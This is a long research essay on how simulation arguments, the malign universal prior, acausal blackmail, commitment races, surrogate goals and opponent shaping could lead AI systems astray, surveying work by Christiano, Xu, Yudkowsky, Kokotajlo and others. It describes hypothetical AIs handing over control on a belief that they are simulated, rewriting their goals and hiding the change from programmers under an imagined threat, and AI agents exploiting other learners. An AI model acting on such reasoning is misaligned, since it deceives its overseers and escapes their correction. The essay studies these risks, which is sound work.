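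If the copies do exist, a million AIs correctly believe that they are copies, and the original, which is the one its operators have to deal with, wrongly believes the same. The original could still learn from experience that it isn't a copy, because no simulator will ever step in, but only after it has acted on the belief. So Christiano's remedy works if the early mistakes do little harm, but not if the first one is to hand over control of a power grid.

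### The universal prior

Christiano also made a version of the argument that doesn't depend on counting copies. It concerns the universal prior (or Solomonoff prior), which assigns a starting probability to every possible sequence of data. Each computer program that prints a sequence adds 2^(−n) to that sequence's weight, where n is the program's length in bits, so a program 10 bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) notes two well-known problems, which are that the weights depend on the choice of programming language and that no computer can calculate them. Theorists still use the prior as an ideal of how to learn from evidence.

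In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that this ideal is "malign". Mark Xu set out the argument at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Suppose we want to predict what a person will type next. One program simulates the person. Another simulates the whole universe from the beginning and then picks out the keyboard, which may take fewer bits because the universe began in a simple state. A third simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have simulated ours and broadcast what the person types. If that universe has very simple laws, the third program may be the shortest, and the inhabitants of that universe control what it prints. They can print correct predictions for years, then print whatever leads to the outcome they prefer when somebody is about to make an important decision. This plan doesn't make the program any longer, because the program contains no instruction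 to carry it out.

Xu estimates that it takes 10 to 1,000 bytes to describe a universe that produces such inhabitants, based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. The data identifying an important decision made with the universal prior would take at least a million bytes, so describing the extra universe adds little by comparison. Its inhabitants also have an advantage that Xu calls the anthropic update. They can concentrate on universes where people use a version of the prior that favours them (he guesses between one in a million and one in a billion) and on important decisions (perhaps one in a thousand), rather than trying to predict well everywhere. Together these give them an advantage of a factor of a billion to a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits. The figures are guesses, but the argument depends on the inhabitants having this advantage.

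Xu argues that rival universes pushing in different directions may not cancel each other out, because a universe's weight falls so steeply with the length of its description that a single simple universe may dominate. Even if a hundred rivals had equal weight, each could act with a 1% probability, so that on average one of them would.

### Objections and replies

The inhabitants of a simulated universe can't see which of its features the program outputs. Christiano addressed this in a discussion of a critical post, *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. He described a very old civilisation that finds its physics suspiciously easy to write as a certain kind of program, and suspects that it exists inside someone else's universal prior. It spends a tiny part of its wealth trying to influence whoever is doing the predicting, writing its message in extreme high-energy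 experiments, in star-sized clumps of matter and with vast numbers of cameras, without ever finding out whether any of it worked.

His critic replied that intelligence doesn't help, because the civilisation has no evidence about the output. A small machine might have 80 instructions that could each print a 0, print a 1 or print nothing, giving about 10^38 combinations, and nothing in the civilisation's physics favours one over another. Christiano answered that the civilisation could ignore the combinations that nobody could control and cover many of the others at once. It only has to do better than its honest competitor, a program that happens to read off one particular camera on Earth, which is also very unlikely. If that is the right comparison, the large number of combinations makes both the civilisation's success and the honest program less likely.

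The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised a different problem in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). No computer can calculate the universal prior, so the inhabitants of a computable universe can't simulate anyone who uses it. This means that although they can influence the prior, they can't work out how they would want to. They can only simulate people who use a practical substitute, which they can't influence because it would favour fast programs, and a program that has to run a whole universe before it makes a prediction is extremely slow. A commenter replied that manipulating something doesn't require simulating it, since one of ten experts who advise a government can guess how it decides whom to trust without a second government to practise on. nostalgebraist answered that the gap between an ideal and its approximation can change the result completely,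 as when the thin layer of air next to a wing makes the real flow differ from what engineers would calculate without it.

This objection seems strong against using the universal prior to describe any real AI. It is weaker against the general worry, because a real AI could think about distant minds loosely, as people do, without running any slow computation.

Cole Wyeth, previously a sceptic, partly accepted the argument in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He was persuaded because the universal prior doesn't assume that its user is a machine inside the world. It therefore doesn't favour data from a robot on an inhabited planet over data from, say, the inside of a star, so receiving the robot's data looks like a coincidence. A simulator who cares only about decision-makers would explain it. A review under Xu's post attributes the problem to the same feature,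 which it calls Cartesian reasoning, and recommends building AIs that don't reason this way. But the first of Arbital's conditions is that the AI sees itself as part of the world. An AI that knows it is a program can ask how many copies of the program are running, and one that doesn't know this still has to explain why it sees what it sees. A design that blocks one version of the argument may therefore leave the AI open to the other.

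Wyeth still saw many obstacles. The other universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have computing power to spare, and contain a civilisation that cares very much about universes it will never see. That civilisation may also have to coordinate with others like it. Our universe has to be computable, and we have to be able to reason about theirs. Wyeth also expected experience to help, because important moments become rarer over time and a predictor would eventually learn that nobody intervenes at them, though this might take many years. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, argued that the simulators can prevent this by stopping each simulation once its moment has passed and starting a new one from a history in which nothing strange has happened, so their share of the weight never falls. A commenter on Wyeth's post pointed out that the AI may already have handed over power by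 the time a promised reward fails to arrive, but eventually agreed with Wyeth that real AIs probably won't have this problem. Wyeth guessed that the universal prior "probably isn't malign" in practice.

### Weighing the stakes as well as the odds

David Matolcsi thinks the universal prior is a distraction. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), he imagines that people ask an honest oracle whether their president will be happier in ten years if they fight some aliens or give in to them. By any normal calculation, they should fight. But the oracle decides that it is probably in a simulation, that most simulators have values closer to the aliens', and that they will show it a contented president only if it recommends surrender, so it does.

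Matolcsi's main point is that people asked for a probability when they needed an expected value. A decision matters much more in the real world than in a simulation that uses little compute. Suppose the AI is 99.9% sure that it is a copy, but would control a billion times as much if it were real. The real case then counts for 0.001 × 1,000,000,000, or a million, and the simulated case for about 1. The AI should act as though it were real, even though it doesn't believe that it is. This also avoids the dispute over how to count observers, unless there are enough copies to outweigh the difference in stakes. Matolcsi says he bets roughly this way himself, though he doubts that the whole argument will matter in practice soon.

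The solution works only for an AI that cares about how much it can achieve in total. Casper notes that an AI with a goal it can almost completely satisfy has more reason to cooperate with a possible simulator, because it has less to gain from being in the real world. A limited-task AI is designed to have such a goal. If it values one finished blueprint equally wherever it is, the stakes are the same in a simulation as in the real world, so it acts on the 99.9% probability that it is in a simulation. The limits that make such an AI safer in other respects would then leave it more open to influence by an imagined simulator.

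## Threats that work only on an agent that considers them

An AI that is certain nobody is simulating it could still give in to a threat from a mind it has only imagined. The reason is easiest to see in ordinary threats. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) pointed out that a threat doesn't work if the target can't receive it. "Stop crying or I'll give you something to cry about" has no effect on a child who is crying too loudly to hear it, and Schelling suspected that children know this.

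Schelling distinguished such threats from warnings. A shop that says it will cut its prices if its competitor does is giving a warning, because it would do that anyway. A threat, in Schelling's sense, is a promise to do something the threatener would rather not do at any point, because it would hurt both sides. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour wants the few cents, and if the threat works it gets them without striking. A target who can't receive the threat can't act on it, so there is no reason to make it.

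Not receiving a threat protects an agent only if the threatener knows it wasn't received. If he wrongly thinks his message got through, he may commit himself, fail to get what he wanted, and then have to carry out the threat, which leaves both sides worse off. Schelling therefore advised soldiers facing a riot to show the crowd that no messages were reaching them, by catching nobody's eye and not blushing at the jeers. The ignorance also has to come before the commitment, so being out of town when the messenger arrives doesn't help if the threatener has already bound himself.

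### Receiving a threat without a message

Schelling gives the example of a witness in custody, where nobody can contact him. He may guess that the defendant's friends would punish him for honest testimony, but they can't intimidate him into lying, because he can't find out what they want him to say. If he could work out their plan by himself, he would know both the lie and the penalty, and custody would no longer protect him.

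An AI with a detailed model of a blackmailer can be threatened without receiving a message, because it can work out the demand and the punishment itself. In Arbital's example, an AI models a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips. The AI concludes that the maximiser will do something terrible unless the AI rewrites its own goals to favour paperclips and hides the change from its programmers.

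The threat depends on the AI predicting that the maximiser will punish refusal, and on the maximiser predicting how an AI of this kind would respond. The maximiser has a reason to adopt a policy of punishing refusal only if the AI would give in, because otherwise the policy would only leave the maximiser worse off. The maximiser also has to follow logical decision theory, or have committed in advance to punishing refusal, because otherwise it would have no reason to punish an AI that has already refused.

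A distant mind can't see whether the AI complied, which ought to make it harder for that mind to threaten the AI. Schelling argued that the secret ballot protects voters from intimidation because they can't prove how they voted, so a punishment can't depend on the vote and is useless as a threat. But someone who could predict each vote accurately wouldn't need proof. A blackmailer that could predict the AI wouldn't need it either, though its prediction would have to be very accurate, and it would be predicting an AI it has never observed.

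### Roko's basilisk

The best-known version of the argument was about people. According to *Roko's basilisk*, LessWrong's history of the episode, a user called Roko argued on the forum in July 2010 that a benevolent future superintelligence might punish people who had known about the dangers of AI but hadn't given all their disposable income to reducing them. The prospect of punishment would lead people to give more, making a good outcome more likely. Those who had thought about the argument would be in the most danger, because they could better predict the AI. Readers named it after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Roko meant it as a reason not to build that sort of AI.

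The history restates the argument with two agents, Alice and Bob, who lives after her. Alice has read Bob's program, so she knows he will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. This seems to force her to pay, though Bob doesn't exist yet. If Bob considered only what his choices cause, Alice would see from his program that he would never bother to punish her.

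Yudkowsky, who had founded the forum, replied angrily, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, which made it famous. He objected to people thinking the argument through. He wrote that a blackmailer has a motive to carry out its threat only if the target thinks about it in "sufficient detail". In the same reply, he proposed another remedy: accept every beneficial deal with distant minds and ignore all blackmail. He wanted people to avoid the detailed thinking until somebody formally proved that this policy works. He later said that he had never thought Roko's scenario was right, but that he had considered the whole class of similar scenarios potentially dangerous.

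In 2014, Yudkowsky explained why he thought the basilisk doesn't work. A blackmailer would prefer that its target believe in the punishment without its having to carry it out. The target therefore has no reason to give in unless she knows enough about the blackmailer to rule out a bluff, and he thought nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough. He withheld some other obstacles in case this one turned out to have a flaw.

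His argument indicates roughly how much detail a predicted threat needs. Suppose the target would lose 5 units by giving in and 20 by being punished. She should give in only if she thinks the blackmailer is more than 25% likely to follow through. Someone with a vague picture of a hostile superintelligence has no good grounds for a figure that high, especially as other imaginable minds might punish her for giving in. An AI that could reproduce the blackmailer's reasoning might have such grounds. So the worry is much more plausible for a powerful AI with detailed models than it was for the forum's readers.

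### Ignorance and refusal compared

The same figures define a small game. If the target concedes, it gives the threatener 5 units. If it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 20 and the threatener loses 1. If there is no threat, both stay at 0.

If a target would model the threat and concede, a threatener that predicts this will commit itself to the punishment, and the target will give up 5 to avoid losing 20. If the target can't consider the threat at all, a threatener that knows this makes no threat, because it can expect only to lose 1 on a pointless punishment. The threatener also makes no threat if the target models the threat perfectly well but the threatener knows that the target will refuse.

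Some threateners commit to a threat no matter how they predict the target will respond, perhaps because they misjudge the target or want to build a reputation. Neither ignorance nor refusal helps against them, and the target loses 20. The table gives the target's result first and the other side's second. The last column adds an honest offer that would be worth 4 to each side. The mind making the offer sends no message, so the AI can learn of the offer only by working out what that mind would want.

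| Target | Threatener that responds to predictions | Threatener that commits regardless | Honest offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models the threat and concedes | −5, +5 | −5, +5 | +4, +4 |
| Cannot consider the threat | 0, 0 | −20, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Models the threat and refuses, as the other side knows | 0, 0 | −20, −1 | +4, +4 |

If stubborn threateners make up a fraction *q* of all potential threateners, a target that refuses loses 20*q* on average, while one that always concedes loses 5 every time. Refusal and ignorance are both better than conceding as long as *q* is below a quarter.

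The threatener also has to be fairly sure that the target will refuse, or it will make the threat anyway. It gains 5 if the target concedes and loses 1 if the target refuses, so it comes out ahead on average whenever the chance of a concession is above one in six. A target that privately intends to refuse will still attract threats if it seems to have a one-in-five chance of giving in.

This gives ignorance one advantage. Schelling thought that genuine ignorance, obstinacy or disbelief might be the best defence because it is more convincing than a pretence. Similarly, an inspector might find it easier to confirm that an AI has no means of modelling blackmailers than to confirm that it would refuse one in a situation it has never faced. But an AI that relies on ignorance may have no policy of refusal to fall back on if its ignorance turns out to be incomplete. Yudkowsky allows for this in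 his 2022 list, where he recommends behaviorism but also considers what would happen if a distant superintelligence blackmailed the AI because behaviorism had failed and the AI's way of making decisions was also flawed.

An AI that refuses to model other agents can miss honest offers, and how much this matters depends on its job. An AI that designs machines loses little by missing a bargain with aliens. One that buys supplies for a company can read its suppliers' offers, but it can't judge which suppliers will keep their word without some model of them.

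### Telling a threat from an offer

An AI that refuses threats and accepts offers has to be able to tell them apart. Suppose a supplier writes that it will stop deliveries unless the customer pays more. If the supplier is losing money at the old price and would stop anyway, it is offering to continue at a price that covers its costs. If it would keep delivering to a customer who never opened the letter, it is making a threat. The letter could be worded the same way in both cases, so the customer has to know what the supplier would do if the letter had no chance of working, and that takes a fairly good model of the supplier.

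So selective refusal takes more modelling than conceding to every threat or ignoring every threat. An agent with a rule against detailed models would find it hard to refuse selectively except in a crude way, such as refusing every deal with anyone who mentions a penalty, which would rule out most ordinary contracts.

A threatener can also make it harder to tell a threat from an offer. It could start doing harm routinely, long before it meets the target, and then offer to stop for a fee. This is an offer compared with what the target is used to, but a threat compared with what the threatener would have done if it had never expected payment. The AI then has to model the threatener's past reasons as well as its present ones, and a capable threatener would have made sure its past reasons were innocent.

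### Who commits first

Logical decision theory seems to support refusal. In the game, a policy of conceding attracts threats and loses 5, while a policy of refusing attracts none from threateners that respond to predictions. An agent that follows the theory should therefore refuse, even when a threatener has already committed itself and conceding would lose less. According to LessWrong, a related point is that even if a theory allows agents to carry out threats against distant minds, it doesn't necessarily lead them to give in to such threats.

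But the threatener can follow the same theory. If it threatens only those who will concede, it gets 5 from each of them and nothing from the rest. If it is known to threaten everyone regardless, and the targets take this as given, they will all do better to concede, and it gets 5 from each. Each side wants the other to take its policy as given and adapt to it, and the theory doesn't determine which side gets its way.

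Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considered agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether somebody's past bad behaviour created their options. He called them bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards, because they usually give in to credible threats. When two of them meet, the one that commits first has a large advantage. In the game of Chicken, for example, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing away his steering wheel.

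Here, committing "first" means committing before learning of the other agent's commitments, regardless of clock time. This gives an agent a reason not to model its adversaries too early. If it decides how to respond to threats before it works out who might threaten it, it can't adjust that decision to suit a particular bully. Schelling noticed something similar about people who bargain by letter. Someone known to be unable to receive letters has an advantage, because the other person's commitment can't deter him from making his own.

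But both agents may commit without knowing about each other. Kokotajlo imagined two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Their ideas of bullying differ slightly, so when they meet years later, they go to war.

His example involved two standard definitions of a fair division, which can conflict. Suppose two AIs must divide 100 units of a resource, and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first can use all 100, but the second can use only 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first gets about 67 and the second about 33. If the first AI has committed itself to 67 and the second to 50, they are demanding 117 units between them, and each can reasonably argue that the other is demanding more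 than its fair share.

An obvious objection is that agents clever enough to make such commitments would see the disaster coming. Kokotajlo replied that the race pushes them to commit before they have thought for long enough, so they may not be clever enough yet. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but he answered that people can't bind themselves nearly as well as software can. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have gone badly if she could have bound herself to do it. He also doubted that concern for reputation would restrain AIs as it restrains people. Even so, he wasn't certain that commitment races would be a big problem.

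One suggested remedy is to give in to unfair demands only some of the time. Suppose the second AI thinks 50 is fair and the first demands 67. If the second accepts just under 75% of the time, the first can expect slightly less than 50 on average, so it gains nothing by demanding more. They fail to agree about a quarter of the time instead of every time. The remedy helps much less in the threat game, where carrying out the punishment reduces the threatener's payoff so little. The target can't concede more than one time in six without making threats profitable, so its average loss to a stubborn threatener only falls from 20 to 17.5.

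In a 2026 online discussion of conflict between AIs, a reader argued that smart agents would solve the whole problem with a rule like this one. A researcher replied that the rule makes it irrational to threaten an agent already known to follow it, but doesn't help if the other side committed itself earlier, when it expected to meet a different kind of agent. This reply seems logically right to me, but it leaves open how often early commitments would go wrong.

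### Decoy goals

Surrogate goals are meant for cases where deterrence fails. Before anyone threatens an AI, its designers give it an extra, unimportant goal, such as avoiding being shot with a water pistol. The AI treats a threat to this goal as seriously as a threat to something that matters. If it minds the water pistol slightly more, threateners should prefer to target the surrogate goal.

In the threat game, the AI would count a soaking as a loss of slightly more than 20. If it would have conceded without the decoy, it still concedes and loses 5, so the decoy doesn't make it harder to exploit. The decoy helps when a threatener commits itself and the AI refuses, because the threatener then fires the water pistol and the AI's makers lose nothing they care about. Without the decoy, they would lose 20 in that case, whether the AI refused the threat or was ignorant of it. The decoy does nothing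 against an enemy that wants to cause real harm for its own sake, and it can't attract threats from anyone who doesn't believe that the AI minds being soaked.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a short history by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs. Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post the next year. Oesterheld later developed a more general version, safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Yudkowsky independently arrived at a similar idea. His 2022 list includes the related proposal that the builders of a limited AI shouldn't give it their full values, even if they could, because a blackmailer could then threaten to bring about whatever those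 values rank as worst.

A decoy may lead an AI to make tougher demands because it expects its conflicts to be harmless, and others may refuse to go along with the decoy for that reason. A decoy also probably has to be in place before either side makes other commitments. Supporters expect advanced AIs to adopt something like a decoy without help, but they worry that developers could rule it out by accident. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval, and a war might then leave nobody to approve a change.

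Vojta Kovarik, who set out formal objections to surrogate goals in 2021, commented in 2026 that he had thought about the subject a lot but kept choosing other research because he couldn't find good enough ways to make progress. He asked for a list of concrete situations in which surrogate goals should help. Without such a list, they are a promising way to limit the damage, but developers can't yet rely on them.

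### Norms instead of simulations

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, thinks the discussion pays too much attention to particular hostile minds. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), he argued that acausal trade (deals between minds that can't communicate but can reason about each other) poses no powerful information hazard to people who think it through carefully. He had heard that the subject had harmed some people's mental health, and he blamed the habit of dwelling on the worst possible trades.

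His first argument is about cost. In the usual story, one civilisation simulates another, which is simulating the first, and so on without end. Critch pointed out that two agents can reach an agreement much more cheaply by proving things about each other. He cited a result called Payor's lemma, which takes six lines. Let *x* be the statement "both agents cooperate". Suppose each agent follows the rule that it will cooperate if it can prove the statement "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true". The argument then runs as follows:

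1. If *x* is true, then "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true" is true as well.
2. So if *x* is provable, that longer statement is also provable.
3. By the agents' rules, if the longer statement is provable, both cooperate, which makes *x* true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together show that if *x* is provable, then *x* is true.
5. Step 4 is the longer statement, and the agents have now proved it.
6. By their rules, both cooperate.

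Each agent needs to know only the other's rule, which may be a few lines long. It doesn't have to run the other agent. If the other agent is a distant mind, the AI has to guess its rule.

Critch thinks norms matter more than one-to-one trades for this reason. An AI can ask what nearly all reasoning beings would find acceptable, much as moral philosophers do, without having to guess what one particular alien wants. His main candidate for such a norm is respect for boundaries, which means not entering or altering what belongs to someone else without consent. A civilisation could also refuse certain kinds of trade, as countries do with embargoes, to influence which norms prevail.

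If this is right, an AI could get much of the benefit of reasoning about other minds from rough models, without reproducing any blackmailer's thoughts. A norm about boundaries would also help it tell threats from offers, because it could treat any harm that crosses a boundary without consent as a threat, whatever the history. That wouldn't settle every case, because two AIs dividing an unclaimed resource have no boundary to appeal to yet.

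Readers raised several objections. One suspected that most participants in any such society would be misaligned AIs that other civilisations had built by accident, which makes its norms hard to guess. Another argued that humanity can't benefit from settled norms while it is still building its first powerful AIs, and Critch agreed. He doesn't expect AIs to discover and obey such norms automatically, and he said that the norms don't solve AI safety. A third reader thought that some simulations would still be worth running, since each method presumably brings diminishing returns. Someone else asked whether Critch had consulted other researchers before publishing his argument that the subject is safe to discuss.

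A commenter on another copy of *Acausal normalcy* asked who counts as a member of this society, and suggested that its members are those who honestly try to work out its norms and follow them, which would automatically exclude anyone who exploits the norms. An excluded blackmailer would lose its trades with the members. Whether that would deter it depends on how much those trades are worth compared with what it can extort, and nobody has an estimate of either.

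## What games and learning experiments show about modelling opponents

Researchers can observe what happens when players model each other in games, whereas nobody can observe how a distant blackmailer treats the AIs that refuse it. In opponent modelling, a player estimates how a particular opponent plays and adapts its own play accordingly. The games are simple enough that researchers can see what a player gains from a correct model and loses from a wrong one.

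Suppose Ann and Ben play rock-paper-scissors for one point a round. In ten rounds, Ben has played rock six times, paper twice and scissors twice. If he continues in those proportions, paper will win 60% of the time and lose 20%, averaging 0.4 points a round. Rock would average 0 and scissors −0.4, so Ann plays paper.

If Ben knows that Ann chooses her moves this way, he plays scissors and wins. Ann adds each new move to her count, but that doesn't help her. Suppose she sticks with her last move whenever two moves look equally good. She loses three rounds with paper before she switches to rock based on her count. Ben has kept the same count, so he switches to paper in the same round, and she loses the next three rounds with rock. She expected to win 0.4 points a round but loses 1.

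Ann could protect herself by choosing each move at random with equal probability. She would then average 0 against anyone, even someone who knew her strategy, though she would also average 0 against a child who always plays rock. If both players do this, they are in a Nash equilibrium, which means neither can do better by changing only their own strategy.

Researchers call Ann's difficulty the "get taught and exploited" problem, a name they credit to Tuomas Sandholm's *Perspectives on multiagent learning* (2007). Ben may have played all those rocks to mislead her. If Ann chose at random during the first ten rounds while she collected data, he lost nothing on average by doing so.

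According to the online post *rock paper scissors is not solved in practice*, 35% of players open with rock, so somebody who knows the statistic should open with paper. The post's author tried this on a friend, who also knew the statistic and won with scissors. In an experiment reported in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, adults played 300 rounds against one of eight programs, each of which looked for a different pattern in their moves. People noticed when a program was using a simple pattern, and some turned it against the program, but they failed to do so when the pattern depended on a more complex sequence of moves.

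### What a wrong model costs

A model of an opponent can fail even when nobody is trying to mislead the modeller. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured this in two-player Texas Hold'em, where each player has two hidden cards. They watched seven poker programs play, typically for 5 million hands each, and counted what each program did in each kind of situation. They then calculated, for each program, the strategy that would win the most against a player with those habits. Finally, they tested each of these counter-strategies against all seven programs and an eighth that played close to a Nash equilibrium.

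The table shows some of the results, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Against A80 | Against PsOpti4 | Average against all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed to beat A60 | +2,170 | −701 | −442 | −142 |
| Designed to beat A80 | −557 | +1,048 | −312 | −148 |
| Designed to beat PsOpti4 | −227 | −231 | +137 | −129 |
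| Near-equilibrium | +93 | +41 | +36 | +56 |

Each counter-strategy did very well against its own target and usually lost to the other programs. A60 was a terrible player, yet it beat every counter-strategy designed for a different program. The near-equilibrium program didn't model anyone and lost to none of the seven, but it won only 93 from A60, when a program with a correct model of A60 would have won 2,170.

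Small errors also mattered. Two nearly identical programs differed only in how long their makers had let them compute. The strategy designed to beat the first still beat the second, but won about 30% less than the strategy designed to beat the second.

McCracken and Bowling (2004) warned in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* that many opponent modellers could do arbitrarily badly against an opponent they can't model. They proposed limiting in advance how much a player could lose if its model was wrong. According to Johanson and colleagues, the calculation this required was too slow even for moderately sized games, and researchers had used it only in rock-paper-scissors.

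### Hedging against a wrong model

Johanson and colleagues proposed a faster method, the restricted Nash response. The player assumes that the opponent follows the model in a certain share of hands and may do anything in the rest. For example, the designer of a poker program might have improved it since the last match, so that it plays 75% of hands as before. The player then chooses the strategy that does best if the opponent does as much damage as possible in the other 25%.

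In Ann's game, the method gives three strategies, depending on how often she thinks Ben will follow the model.

| Ann's strategy | Average if Ben follows the model | Average if Ben does his worst | Best if Ben follows the model in |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three moves at random | 0 | 0 | under 56% of rounds |
| One-third rock, two-thirds paper | +0.27 | −0.33 | 56–83% of rounds |
| Always paper | +0.40 | −1 | over 83% of rounds |

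The middle strategy keeps two-thirds of the possible gain with one-third of the risk. If Ben follows the model in 75% of rounds and plays whatever hurts Ann most in the rest, the strategy earns her about 0.12 points a round, compared with 0.05 for always playing paper. Johanson and colleagues found the same pattern in poker, where a player could become much harder to exploit by winning only slightly less against the opponent it had modelled. Each poker strategy took less than a day to compute.

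The percentage is the weak point because Ann gets her confidence in the model from Ben's past moves, and if Ben was misleading her, he has inflated her confidence too. Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, therefore add a separate safety margin, which limits the damage even if the player is confident and wrong. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes a player that keeps a set of strategies the opponent might be using and narrows it as it sees more moves. With high probability, the player does better than it could guarantee without a model. The experiments used repeated rock-paper-scissors and robot table tennis. The method presumably works less well against an opponent who behaves one way while the player is learning and another way later.

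A player can also start from equilibrium and move away from it gradually. The program in Ganzfried and Sandholm's *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* started with a model of its opponent as an equilibrium player, then updated the model based on the opponent's play. It could exploit opponents after a small number of hands. Still, Ganzfried (2025) judged in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* that opponent modelling had so far had quite limited success in games with hidden information. Ann's count would eventually be right about an opponent who never changed his habits. Existing methods don't guarantee even that in poker, partly because a player who folds doesn't show his cards.

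### Risking only what the opponent gives away

In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed that a player can exploit an opponent and still be sure of averaging at least as much as an equilibrium strategy guarantees, but only in games where the opponent can make mistakes called gifts. A gift is a choice that lowers the opponent's expected payoff even against a player following an equilibrium strategy. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability, and every move averages 0 against it. A player who tries to exploit an opponent in that game therefore risks averaging below 0.

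Suppose Ben has a fourth move, mud, which loses 2 points to everything. Mud is a dominated move, since any other move would serve him better whatever Ann did. If he plays it once while Ann is playing at random, she gains 2 points and can then play paper for two rounds, risking only the points she gained. If Ben has foreseen this and plays scissors both times, she is back at 0, which she could have guaranteed herself anyway.

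Ann can't treat an ordinary win as a gift. Suppose she plays one round at random and, whenever she wins, risks the point by playing paper in the next round. If Ben expects this, he plays scissors and takes the point back. She then wins a point and loses it again a third of the time, draws a third of the time, and loses a third of the time, so she averages −1/3. To measure a gift, she has to count what her random strategy would earn on average against Ben's move.

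In a large game, the player usually can't compute an exact equilibrium. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2023), a later paper with the same main title, therefore gives a weaker guarantee. The player starts with an imperfect strategy, and trying to exploit the opponent will never leave it worse off than that strategy's worst case. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also defines safety in a way that allows for the player's ordinary strategy already being exploitable.

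These guarantees are most useful against bad players. If her opponent never makes the mistake of playing mud, Ann gains nothing she can safely gamble, so she has to either play at random or take a real risk. A hostile superintelligence would presumably make few such mistakes.

### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

In all these games, one player's gain is the other's loss, but in the prisoner's dilemma both can gain. The two copies of one program played this game earlier, with the same scores: each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that when two players repeat this game many times, one can fix the relation between their scores, whatever the other does.

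For example, an extortioner can make sure that its surplus is three times its opponent's. A player's surplus is its average score minus the 1 point it would get if both always defected. The extortioner needs to remember only the last round. The table gives the probability that it cooperates in the next one.

| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from last round | Extortioner's surplus minus three times the opponent's |
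|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 13/26 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is always 26 times the column before it. Over a long match, the changes in the extortioner's behaviour average out to zero, because it can't keep starting to cooperate more often than it stops. The last column therefore also averages out to zero, so the extortioner's surplus is three times the opponent's.

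An opponent that simply adapts will try cooperating a little more often, and its score will rise. It will eventually cooperate in every round and average 1.91 points while the extortioner averages 3.73, although they could have had 3 each. The adapting player has no reason to suspect a problem, since every change it made improved its score.

Press and Dyson pointed out that a player who recognises the extortioner is in an ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Someone facing an extortioner can likewise refuse by defecting in every round, which brings both scores down to 1 point a round. That player then loses 0.91 points a round, and the extortioner loses 2.73.

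Whether refusal is worthwhile depends on the extortioner. A fixed program never changes its strategy, so refusing it only loses points, as with the stubborn threateners in the previous section. An extortioner that can learn might start to cooperate, and the player would then get 1.09 more per round than by submitting. If this took 100 rounds of refusal, the player would make up the lost points after 84 rounds of cooperation. To choose between refusing and submitting, the player needs a model of how the extortioner will respond, and a player that only adapts gets extorted without making that choice.

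### Steering another player's learning

An extortioner takes advantage of the way its opponent adapts, and in opponent shaping a program learns to do this for itself. An ordinary learning program changes its strategy to raise its score against the opponent's current strategy. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method called LOLA, in which a program first works out how changing its own strategy would affect the opponent's next change, and takes this into account. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners tended to end up defecting. Two LOLA learners mostly learned to cooperate and to punish defection with defection.

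The online essay *opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation* starts with equals like these, who can learn to cooperate. It then considers a shaper that meets a less sophisticated opponent, where the influence goes mostly one way. Finally, it turns to AI systems that shape human behaviour. The essay stresses that the methods take few resources to run and that researchers can already do the experiments.

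Lu and colleagues demonstrated one-sided influence in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022). Their program treated the whole course of its opponent's learning as one long game, and learned from many such games how to influence the result. Against ordinary learners in the prisoner's dilemma, it found an extortion strategy like those Press and Dyson had described. When two such programs trained together, they reached cooperative outcomes.

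Language models can do something similar. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), Segura, Hailes and Musolesi trained language-model agents to influence how other language-model agents learned. In competitive games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the shapers led the other agents into exploitable behaviour. In games where both sides could gain from coordination, the shapers improved the joint result.

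Shaping works only on an opponent that keeps learning. A language model that is no longer being trained can still change its behaviour within a conversation, but the change doesn't last unless the model has memory or its developers later train it on the conversation. The games in these experiments are also tiny compared with the tasks a deployed assistant handles.

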